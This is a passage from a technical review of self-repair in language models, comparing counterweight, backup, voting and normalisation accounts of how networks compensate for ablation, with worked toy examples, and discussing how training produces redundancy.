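A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 in the undamaged network, where the dose is 1, so it opposes the right answer. It contributes +0.5 at dose 0 and +1.5 at dose −1, following the same straight line throughout. Some of its information about the answer arrives by other routes, and this becomes visible as the opposition to the core fades. A researcher who compared only the undamaged network with the swapped one would see the unit go from opposing the right answer to strongly supporting it, and might mistakenly conclude that the damage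 had recruited it.

The table gives the contributions of one counterweight neuron in each model, in logits summed over the true and false statements. The last column comes from pushing the core far past its partner's value.

| Model and layer of the neuron | Undamaged (dose 1) | Full swap (dose −1) | Exaggerated swap (dose −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
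| Qwen, layer 27 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral, layer 31 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

All four neurons oppose the verdict in the undamaged model, and their opposition shrinks when the core is swapped. Within the natural range, only the Gemma neuron comes to support the verdict substantially. The Qwen neuron still opposes the right answer after a full swap, and the effects of the Llama and Mistral neurons end up close to zero. The larger positive values appear at doses that no ordinary prompt would produce.

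The repair attributed to these units is also modest. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that the units restored between 6% and 11% of the lost margin in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, and between 11% and 27% in the versions before instruction tuning. In Llama, the counterweight in the table changed by 0.14 when the swap reduced the margin by 4.1. So even if the rule is right, the units tested account for a small part of what a network might restore.

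### How well the rule holds

The units came from a list that Ahmad and colleagues drew up before running any doses. It contained neurons, and some directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, that directly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". The core could influence 81 of these. The researchers fitted the linear rule at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The last column gives the share of the variation at the new doses that the rule explained.

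| Model | Units tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Variation explained at new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

The figure of 68 out of 81 counts the units whose slope differed reliably from zero, regardless of how well a straight line fit them. Ahmad and colleagues also note that the ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to units chosen for their effect on truth-related words.

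The new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve through the original points would have predicted the new results fairly well. A quadratic curve through the original three points had about one-sixth of the straight line's squared error. The slope barely changed when the researchers allowed for this curvature, so a line is a reasonable summary. The results are evidence against units that stay inactive until the core's signal falls below some level and then suddenly switch on, but they are weaker evidence against a backup that responds gradually.

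A unit with a negative slope can also support the right answer throughout, and support it more when the core fails. One direction in a Mistral attention head has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so it adds about 0.22 to the margin in the undamaged model and 0.39 after a full swap. The backup unit in the previous section's opening example can be described the same way. It adds 0.1 while the primary works and 1.2 once the primary is removed, which matches own = 1.2 and γ = −1.1. Opposition being released is therefore the better description only for units that start below zero, like the four in the table of contributions.

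Ahmad and colleagues also asked whether the network's weights alone can predict how strongly a unit responds. They compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions the later unit reads, using random units in the same layer as a baseline. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, whether positive or negative, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the connection is a standing feature of the network. But the same measure predicted the units' contributions in the undamaged model about equally well, so it may partly reflect a unit's general influence. The measure can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

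Normalisation explains little of these results. In the three models where the researchers checked, it could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the main counterweight's contribution, and rescaling by a positive number cannot turn opposition into support. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing one activation with another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting one does.

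The evidence comes from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single position in the text. Beyond a dose of −1, most units respond less than the line predicts, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the rule only for the natural range. They also leave open whether a unit's contribution changes because a changed input gives it a different activation or because later parts of the network use its output differently.

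### The name-completion heads on the same scale

Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule on units they had not chosen, in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small. Their core was two of the three name movers, both in layer 9. The prompts in each pair had the two names swapped, and they used 300 pairs at every dose. Ten known heads in layers 10 and 11 could respond to the intervention.

Seven of the ten followed the rule, all with negative slopes: the copy-suppressing head, five of the backup name movers and the third original name mover. The copy-suppressing head's slope was −0.886, seven times the next largest (−0.127). The intervention should have no effect through this route on heads in the same layer or earlier, and none of twelve such heads had a reliable slope.

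Two of the three exceptions were backup name movers whose slopes were too small to distinguish from zero. One of them, head 6 in layer 10, had tripled its direct contribution in Gong and colleagues' removal experiment. The results are compatible because the two studies intervened on different sets of name movers and measured different effects. However, they show that a head's apparent role depends on the method.

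The remaining exception was the other opposing head, in layer 11, whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the copy-suppressing head was affecting it, so they added that head to the core and repeated the experiment. The response became almost straight, with the share of variation explained rising from 0.41 to 0.97, so one opposing head can distort the measurement of another.

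From these slopes, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup found in this circuit is the release of a coupling that was active all along. This fits the copy-suppressing head well, since earlier work had independently identified it as an opponent. The case is less clear for the five backup name movers, because the eight known backups, as a group, already supported the right name before Gong and colleagues removed anything, and a gradual backup would also produce a negative slope.

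### Layers that correct each other

If released opposition explains much of self-repair, opposition should be common in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found it between neighbouring layers. They recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens and calculated the cosine similarity between the contributions of each pair of layers. A negative value means the layers write in partly opposite directions.

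In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart were not opposed on average. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network and absent from untrained models. The MLP parts seem to do most of the correcting.

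Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels some directions in its predecessor's output almost completely and reinforces others by about half. They used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes its response to small changes in its input. They suggest that one layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this directly.

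Patrawala and colleagues also varied the strength of the earlier layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion, as it would if that layer were responding directly to the earlier layer's output. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer began to write in the same direction as the missing signal, most strongly in early layers. If the opposition had merely ended, the similarity between the next layer's output and the missing signal would have been close to zero. Either a counterweight with other sources of information or a backup could produce this reversal, and they caution that it may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

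The two families without this pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, so correction between whole layers can't be a general explanation for them. Opposition from a single head, such as the copy-suppressing one, is still possible in that model.

A broader measurement suggests that opposition is widespread. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites a finding by Oskin (2026) that, across 18 models, the contributions lowering the predicted token's logit were, in total, a median of seven times as large as those raising it. A model can still predict a token despite such opposition if the other tokens' logits are even lower. There is therefore plenty of opposition that an ablation could release, but the total doesn't show how much of it depends on any particular earlier unit.

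## Which experiments tell these accounts apart

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues describe certain attention heads in GPT-2 small as exerting a constant opposition that ablation releases. Gong and colleagues describe the same heads as backups that become active after damage. To choose between these accounts, we need to know what result each experiment would give under each one.

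The table gives each account's predictions, assuming that account is the whole explanation. The primary is the unit under test, and a later unit is one that might compensate when the primary is removed. "Loss" means the drop in the logit gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Freezing a unit means holding it at its output from the undamaged run.

| Test | Voting | Switched backup | Counterweight | Normalisation |
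|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the primary alone | Loss equals direct effect | Loss below direct effect | Loss below direct effect | Loss usually below direct effect |
| Ablate the primary and a later unit together | Sum of the separate losses | More than the sum | More than the sum | Slightly more than the sum |
| Weaken the primary in steps | Later outputs stay constant | Later output stays constant, then jumps | Later output changes steadily, starting from opposition | Later outputs stay constant, but their effects all grow by one factor |
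| Ablate the primary and freeze later units | No further loss | Further loss | Further loss | No further loss |
| Ablate the primary and freeze normalisation | No change | Repair remains | Repair remains | Repair disappears |
| Set the primary to a natural value where the behaviour is absent | One share of the support | Enough support by itself | Less than its direct effect | Roughly its direct effect |

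The experiment in the first row distinguishes voting from the other accounts if the researcher also measures the direct effect. Under the voting account, the other voters don't respond to the ablation, so the gap shrinks by the primary's whole contribution.

The prediction for voting in the second row holds if we measure the logit gap, but not if we only record whether the behaviour survives, as the earlier example with five voters shows.

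Under the normalisation account, later units write exactly what they wrote before the ablation, so freezing them has no effect. The loss from ablating both units slightly exceeds the sum of the losses from ablating each alone, because each single ablation also enlarges the other unit's contribution, and ablating both removes that gain.

The last row is relevant to the control-point account. The table omits this account because it is about how strong a clamp's effect is, and it can be true alongside any of the four. A counterweight opposes an added signal just as it opposes an ordinary one, so the clamp's net effect is smaller than the primary's direct effect.

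### Why growth after removal does not reveal a switch

Let s be the primary's signal, and let a later unit's activation be

activation = b − g·s,

where b comes from other sources and g is a fixed positive weight. If each unit of signal or activation adds 1 to the logit gap, then

gap = s + (b − g·s).

While the primary is intact, ablating the later unit reduces the output by b − g·s. Once the primary is removed, s is zero and the same ablation reduces the output by b. The reduction has grown by g·s, a fixed proportion of the lost signal, even though the later unit follows the same rule in both cases.

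We can compare this unit, with s = 2, b = 0.9 and g = 0.4, to a true switch that turns on when less than 40% of the signal remains.

| Share of the primary's signal left | Steady unit | Switched unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The top and bottom rows alone don't distinguish the two units, since both grow by 0.8. Freezing either unit at 0.1 after removing the primary adds 0.8 to the loss. In both cases, removing the primary alone gives a loss of 1.2, removing the other unit alone gives 0.1, and removing both gives 2.1, which is 0.8 more than the sum of the separate losses. Growth after removal and the freezing test therefore show that a unit produces the repair, but not that the damage recruited it. A kink in the dose response, like the one between 50% and 25%, would show a switch.

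Such a kink needs no special backup machinery, because many artificial neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 0.9 − 0.9·s) outputs zero as s falls from 2 to 1, then rises to 0.9 as s falls to 0. Its weights are fixed, like a counterweight's, but it is idle before the damage and active afterwards, as the takeover account claims.

A smooth average doesn't exclude switches either. If a unit switches at a different level on each prompt and these levels are evenly spread, its average output rises in a straight line. Detecting the switches would require dose curves for individual prompts.

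The growth score does contain some information about where a unit started, because it compares squared sizes. For the steady unit it is proportional to

b² − (b − g·s)² = g·s·(2b − g·s),

which is positive only if b is more than half of g·s. A unit that moves from −0.6 to 0.2 also restores 0.8 of the gap, but its score is negative because its squared size falls from 0.36 to 0.04. The score thus tends to pass over units that mainly oppose the primary.

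One of Gong and colleagues' comparisons fits this. They also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution, which identified the known backups slightly better than the growth score did (a ROC-AUC of 0.971 against 0.941). But the copy-suppressing head repeatedly appeared in this ranking's top eight. Freezing those eight heads reduced the margin by 1.62, compared with 0.90 for the growth score's top eight.

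### What the measurements on both sides allow

Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps and measured how much margin the model lost at each step when they ablated a known backup. The average loss per head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, as the formula b − g·s predicts, and there is no visible kink. Removing the three name movers one after another also gave a gradual rise, from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. Both series average over prompts and heads, so abrupt switches at different levels in different prompts or heads remain possible.

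The straight lines in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are also averages over prompts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't describe a unit that has almost no effect in the undamaged network and becomes active only under ablation, and that their results don't exclude such units.

A backup that has no effect before the primary is damaged can still produce a straight line. In the model that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, the push towards the right answer has strength q + (1 − q)·b, where q is the primary's state and b, the backup, is normally 1. Ablating b reduces this strength by 1 − q, so if q falls gradually from 1 to 0, the effect of the ablation rises in a straight line from zero.

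The two papers are therefore compatible on most points. Gong and colleagues' account requires the heads to carry repair, which the freezing test supports. Ahmad and colleagues' account requires the response to be roughly proportional to the lost signal, which the graded removals support. The papers still disagree about what the heads do before any damage, and the answer differs between heads. The copy-suppressing head opposes the right name, while the eight known backups, taken together, already favor it a little.

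Two other findings do less to tell these accounts apart than they seem to. The known backups gained importance when the name movers were missing, but not when Gong and colleagues removed other heads whose removal did similar damage. A counterweight would be just as specific, because it responds only to the signal it reads. Ahmad and colleagues could largely rank the slopes of ten GPT-2 heads from the weights alone, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They did this by comparing the name movers' output directions with each head's query weights, which help determine where the head attends. The result is evidence for a fixed connection, but the silent neuron described above has fixed connections too.

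The role of normalisation is easier to settle. When Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with the normalising factors held at their original values, the known backups kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling accounts for about a fifth of it. In Gemma, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling enlarged contributions on false statements by 8 to 10% at every swap strength they checked, while the main counterweight's contribution rose from 0.62 to 2.73. Because the effect of rescaling stayed nearly constant, it can't explain this more than fourfold rise.

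All these tests also depend on choosing the right set of primary units. If the set is too small, the units left out keep carrying the signal. In models with two core neurons, weakly clamping both moved the later units by more than the sum of the effects of clamping each alone. If the set is too large, intervening on it also disrupts other parts of the model. When Gong and colleagues added one unrelated head to the three name movers, the growth score identified the known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.74 when they added four.

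### Restoring a unit and corrupting it

The tests so far damage a working network, but a researcher can also repair one unit in a run that fails, as in Che and Li's installation test. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda call this "denoising". It copies a unit's activation from a run on a clean prompt, where the network produces the behaviour, into a run on a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't. "Noising" copies in the other direction.

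A hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how noising and denoising differ. An attention head carries information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the representations of both words, because the circuit needs all of them. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron does because its clean value already reflects both words. So when restoring one late unit recovers the output, earlier components may still have been needed to compute that unit's value.

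Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, whose members show up under denoising but not under noising. This fits some backups better than others. The backup in the earlier example adds only 0.1 while the primary works, so denoising it, by copying its clean value into a corrupted run, restores almost nothing. Noising it also does almost nothing, because the primary still works. To find such a backup, a researcher has to remove the primary first. By contrast, the idle unit in Gong and colleagues' proof has an activation of 1 even in the clean run, so copying that value into a run where the primary has failed restores the whole push.

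The corrupted prompt also determines what either procedure can find. If it replaces John and Mary with other names but keeps the sentence structure, a head that tracks only the position of the repeated name has the same activation in both runs. Copying that activation from one run to the other therefore changes nothing, no matter how important the head is.

### Effects that do not pass along a chain

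Besides missing overdetermined causes, single interventions can mislead us about chains of causes. Mueller points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, so even if B depends on A and C depends on B, C may not depend on A.

A counterweight with g = 1 is an example, because the gap is then s + (b − s) = b. The later unit depends on the primary and the gap depends on the later unit, but changing the primary doesn't change the gap. A circuit diagram built from tests of neighbouring units would show a route from the primary to the answer, even though changing the primary would not change the answer.

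In 2026, Vaidyanathan, Mueller and others found that the measured effect of patching one unit includes interactions with other units, according to a summary by Ahmad and colleagues. In the name-completion task, these interactions grow in proportion to the distance between the original value and the patched one, and their sign depends on the head's role. This agrees with the gradual responses described above.

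### Patches that open an unused route

An intervention can also succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues describe this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which examines patches to a direction in a layer's activity instead of a whole unit. Take a network with input x and three units:

output = 2·h₂ + h₃, where h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x.

Nothing reads h₁, so it is disconnected. The output would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so it is dormant. The network computes its output using only h₃.

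Now suppose a researcher patches the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise equally, copying from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ must rise from 1 to 3, so the patch adds 1 to each unit. The output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3, the same as in the run with x = 3. The patch worked by giving h₂ a value it never otherwise takes, though the result seems to show where the network stores x.

The patched sum was at a natural value, so keeping a patch within the natural range is not enough. Each affected unit also has to stay within its own range. Patching more directions at once doesn't help either, since Makelov and colleagues show that the illusion remains when the added directions hardly vary with the feature.

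*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares Makelov and colleagues' results on the name-completion task with patches to whole layers. Patching an illusory direction in one MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the layer's entire output increased it by 8%. Such a mismatch suggests an illusion but does not prove one, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching its whole site. An illusion can also occur without a mismatch, since the illusory patch and the full patch have the same effect in a toy example like the one above. A more direct check is whether natural pairs of inputs ever differ along the direction that the output depends on.

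The claim remains in dispute. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. For single units, both sides are partly right. Clamping h₂ to 1.5 adds 3 to the output, so the unit can control the output, but ablating h₂ never changes anything because h₂ is already zero. A dormant unit like this can be sufficient without being necessary even with no voter, backup or counterweight, which makes it the purest case of the control-point account.

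### Choosing the replacement value

An ablation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the unit carried about the input, and only this damage measures how important that information was. Spoofing gives later units false information, as when a head that carried "Mary" now carries "Susan", or puts them into a state that never occurred in training.

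To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which sets the unit to the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with U = a, original output),

where L is a measure of the difference between the two outputs. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average. A randomly drawn replacement produces an average of the damage done by various constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

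For the median attention head or MLP layer in the name-completion task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. Ahmad and colleagues found a related problem with mean ablation. For one name mover, the mean lay outside the interval between its values on the two prompts in 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another.

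*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, later adopted the method. It starts each unit's constant at the unit's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, minimising the error on the task instead of the distance from the original model's output. The resulting constant could therefore correct errors the original model made.

Optimal ablation removes the arbitrary choice of replacement value, but it doesn't solve redundancy. Other units that promote the same output still compensate for a missing one, and later units still respond to its loss. The best constants also change when a researcher ablates several units together, so each joint test needs a new search. The inputs need to include cases without the behaviour. If every test prompt calls for "an", the best constant for an "an" neuron may be its usual high value, and the neuron will look unnecessary.

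Comparing two ablated states may be less sensitive to the replacement value than using single ablations. In Gong and colleagues' tests, single ablations identified the known backups with a ROC-AUC that ranged from 0.60 with zeroing to 0.75 with mean replacement. The growth score, which compares two ablated states, stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 across four kinds of replacement.

### A worked verdict on one channel

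Suppose a language model answers some prompts in French and others in English, and a researcher is studying its channel 12. The gap is the logit of the right French word minus that of the right English word, and the model answers in French when it is positive. Each French prompt has an English partner that asks the same question. To ablate channel 12 on a French prompt, the researcher replaces its value with the one it takes on the English partner. The researcher suspects that a later attention head, H, acts as a backup for channel 12.

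| Prompts | Intervention | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| French | None | 4.0 |
| French | Ablate channel 12 | 3.2 |
| French | Ablate channel 12, freeze normalisation | 2.9 |
| French | Ablate channel 12, freeze normalisation and H | 2.1 |
| French | Ablate channel 12, freeze normalisation and all later units | 2.0 |
| French | Zero H, freeze normalisation | 4.3 |
| French | Ablate channel 12 and zero H, freeze normalisation | 2.4 |
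| English | None | −4.0 |
| English | Give channel 12 its French value, freeze normalisation | −2.9 |

The gap falls from 4.0 to 2.0 when nothing later can respond, so the channel's direct effect is 2.0. The gap ordinarily falls by only 0.8, so the network restores 1.2. Normalisation accounts for 0.3 of this, H for 0.8 and the other later units for 0.1.

Zeroing H alone raises the gap by 0.3, so H opposes French in the undamaged model. When the researcher moves channel 12 towards its English value in four equal steps, H's contribution rises from −0.3 to −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and it rises as evenly on individual prompts. H is therefore a counterweight that also has some support for French of its own, and it shows no switch at these doses. The joint loss of 1.6, twice the sum of the separate losses, is consistent with this, but a switched backup would produce the same loss.

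Even without H's repair, the average gap would be 2.0, which is enough for the model to answer in French, so the repair doesn't explain why it still does. Other units already support French, as in the voting account, though these tests don't identify them. If the effects are the same on every prompt, repair changes the answer only where the original gap is between 0.8 and 2.0.

Setting the channel to its natural French value on English prompts raises the gap by 1.1 and almost never changes the output language. Clamping it to ten times its largest natural value produces French on 95% of those prompts.

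On these prompts, the results show at most that channel 12 is sufficient for French only far outside its natural range. It contributes at natural values, but the model can usually produce French without it because other units supply enough support. Head H normally opposes the channel's effect. When the channel is ablated, H opposes it less, which restores 40% of the channel's direct effect. These results don't justify calling channel 12 the model's French channel, or calling H a backup that switches on after the ablation.

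## How redundant circuits arise during training

Nobody removes attention heads from a language model in ordinary use, so the ability to withstand their removal looks like a waste of parameters, a puzzle McGrath and colleagues raise about the Hydra effect. Training changes a network's weights only to reduce its error on the training data, and redundant components don't seem to reduce the error of an undamaged network. Either the redundancy reduces the error in some less obvious way, or training produces it as a side effect. The proposed explanations also differ in whether they predict voters, backups or counterweights.

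### Gradient descent shares the work

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the error, or loss. Suppose two units add w₁ and w₂ to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² / 2.

The derivative with respect to either weight is w₁ + w₂ − 1, so both weights always change by the same amount. If they start at (0.3, 0.1), the output is 0.6 too low, so each weight gains 0.3 and training ends at (0.6, 0.4). Both units end up contributing to the output, although one could have produced all of it.

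This produces voters, but the network can't yet lose one safely, because removing the first unit leaves an output of only 0.4. In language models, the redundancy comes from the loss function. If g is the logit gap between the right word and its only rival, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which keeps falling as g grows. Where the right word is predictable, training therefore widens the gap far beyond what the model needs to choose correctly. In the earlier example of five units that each add 2 to the gap, the model can lose any four and still pick the right word.

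The even growth depends on each unit having a single weight. In most networks a signal passes through several weights in a row, and its contribution is their product. If a contribution c is the product of two equal weights a and b, the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so c grows at a rate proportional to its size. A larger contribution then grows faster than a smaller one, but the ratio between them stays fixed. With three weights in a row, the ratio increases. The table shows the final sizes of two contributions if training takes small steps and the weights within each product start out equal.

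| Starting contributions | One weight each | Product of two weights | Product of three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.81 and 0.19 |
| 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.93 and 0.07 |

So gradient descent can share a task almost equally or leave most of it to whichever unit had an early lead.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found signs of both in a small transformer with two attention layers. Each input showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. For a while it guessed between the two labels, then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Head 3 emerged first and remained the strongest.

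Removing any head except head 3 made almost no difference. Without head 3, the network was still about 98% accurate, roughly the same as when the other seven heads were removed instead. These heads are voters, because they run in parallel in the network's last layer. Singh and colleagues trained the network without dropout, so this kind of sharing can arise even when no units are randomly disabled during training.

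They then repeated the training with only one second-layer head active, trying each head in turn from the same starting weights. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, but later than the full set. The extra heads are therefore unnecessary for the final behaviour but speed up learning. The same happens in the toy example, where two weights close the gap to the target twice as fast as one.

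Head 3 was also the fastest to learn alone, which fits the idea that the heads race and an early lead compounds. The other heads fit this idea less well. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest alone, perhaps because head 3 helped it.

### Dropout

Suppose dropout switches off units at random at each training step, keeping each one with probability p, and divides the surviving outputs by p so that the average output stays the same. If units contribute w₁, w₂ and so on to an output with target y, the expected squared error is

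(y − Σwᵢ)² + ((1 − p) / p) · Σwᵢ².

The second term is the variance that dropout adds. Each unit contributes wᵢ / p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its contribution has mean wᵢ and variance wᵢ² · (1 − p) / p. The variances add because the units drop out independently.

For a given total contribution, Σwᵢ² is smallest when all the units contribute equally. With p = 0.9 and a total of 1, the added error is 0.111 if one unit makes the whole contribution, 0.058 if two units split it 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.056 if they split it evenly. With ten equal units, it falls to 0.011. Without dropout, all these arrangements would have the same error.

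The derivation explains voting but not conditional backup, because the weights are fixed and no unit contributes more when another is missing. In a deeper network, a later unit that filled in for a missing earlier one would also reduce the expected error under dropout, but that doesn't show that training finds such units.

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) tested how dropout affects image-processing networks. They measured how quickly the variation in a layer's activity falls off from its strongest pattern to its weakest. A steep fall means a few patterns account for most of the variation, so many neurons carry overlapping information. Networks trained with more dropout generally showed a steeper fall. A network trained without dropout still had some redundancy, mostly in its early and late layers.

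One proposed explanation is that losses accumulate across layers. If each of N layers loses a fraction D of its units, a code with no redundancy keeps (1 − D)^N of its capacity, whereas one that corrects errors at each layer can keep 1 − D. With D = 0.2 and five layers, that is 33% compared with 80%. However, the measurements are of overlap in activity, so they don't show that a behaviour survives ablation or that any unit responds to an ablation.

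McGrath and colleagues observed the Hydra effect, a form of self-repair, in a language model trained without dropout, which shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They conclude that dropout doesn't cause backup behaviour in language models, but it could still make self-repair stronger or more common. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in their dropout rate.

Dropout may even discourage some forms of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout might be why neighbouring layers don't oppose each other in GPT-2 and Phi, because Phi-3 applies it after the attention and MLP parts much as GPT-2 does. The comparison is tentative, and the model families also differ in other ways.

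### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues propose that gradient descent may occasionally break one component of a network while improving something else. A network that tolerates the loss would then do better during training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards. They call this damage "natural dropout" and stress that the idea is a conjecture. They also mention an alternative explanation that others have suggested, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

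The conjecture lacks a mechanism, because gradient descent responds to the current loss and can't account for future damage. But past damage could create redundancy. When a head breaks, the loss rises and gradient descent strengthens other units that can do the same job. These substitutes may remain if the original head later recovers. They would be voters if they stayed active alongside it, and backups if they became inactive whenever it worked.

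### Short paths through residual networks

The residual stream offers a signal many routes through a network. With two layers, f₁ and f₂, and an input x, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

In a two-layer network with a shortcut around each layer, a signal can pass through both layers, either one, or neither. With n such layers there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one layer removes only the half that run through it. A network without shortcuts has only one path, which runs through every layer, so deleting any layer breaks it.

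Veit and colleagues (2016) deleted layers from trained image classifiers with residual connections. McGrath and colleagues summarise the results: the networks behaved like ensembles of shallower networks, the paths that mattered were mostly short, and layers often didn't depend on one another. Residual connections also carry gradients directly to every layer, so layers at different depths can learn to correct the same error together, like w₁ and w₂ in the toy example.

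But we learn little about what the surviving paths contribute by counting them. Half the paths could survive a deletion without any of them carrying the right name to the output. The ensemble account also treats the paths as independent voters, so it doesn't explain why a later attention layer would add more to a logit after an earlier one is deleted.

### Opposition that improves predictions

A counterweight can be useful in the undamaged network, in which case self-repair needs no purpose of its own. Suppose some heads copy a word from earlier in the text and raise its probability to 0.95, but in such contexts the word is right only 70% of the time. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the average loss is

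−0.7 · ln 0.95 − 0.3 · ln 0.05 = 0.93.

Lowering the probability to 0.70, which shrinks the logit gap from 2.94 to 0.85, reduces the loss to 0.61. Training therefore favours a later head that cancels about 71% of the copying signal. If a researcher then removes the copying heads, the gap falls by 0.85 instead of 2.94, and the opposing head appears to have compensated for the removal.

GPT-2 small contains a head that works much like this. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues found that this copy-suppressing head, in layer 10, reduces the model's loss on its training distribution. Half of that benefit came from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of a sample of these were cases of copy suppression. In one setting, copy suppression also explained 39% of self-repair.

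Copy-suppressing heads can also help with the name-completion task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that these heads lower the wrong name's score in the Pythia models, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right name's score.

Suppression appears early in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced a suppressing head in Pythia-160M back through the model's saved checkpoints. At step 2,000, when test performance was lowest, the head gave the second mention of a word only 0.009 of its attention. By step 3,000, when performance was recovering, this had risen to 0.849, and the head's suppressing output had grown about 40-fold. The timing suggests that suppression contributed to the recovery. However, the researchers had chosen the head for its role in the finished model, so the trace can't show whether other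 heads suppressed the word earlier.

Opposition between whole layers also develops during training. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints from each of three OLMo models. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then strengthened. This happened despite weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero and should discourage one layer from writing what the next erases unless doing so reduces the loss.

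The corrections were most frequent on tokens that depend heavily on context, such as numbers, dates and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 corrections between neighbouring layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Another 1,000 tokens of preceding text added about one correction per token. This fits the suggestion that layers remove interpretations unsuited to the context.

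The by-product explanation is therefore better supported than natural dropout, but it explains only counterweights. It doesn't explain why some units that already support the right answer support it more after damage, as the known backups in GPT-2 small do as a group.

### Many weight settings for one function

In the first toy example, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same output and loss. Real networks have similar freedom on a much larger scale. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this freedom degeneracy, a word that biologists use differently. The paper draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that predicts a bias towards solutions with more of this freedom, because they occupy more of the space of possible weights.

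The theory measures this space. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The learning coefficient is

λ = the limit of ε · d ln V(ε) / dε as ε approaches zero.

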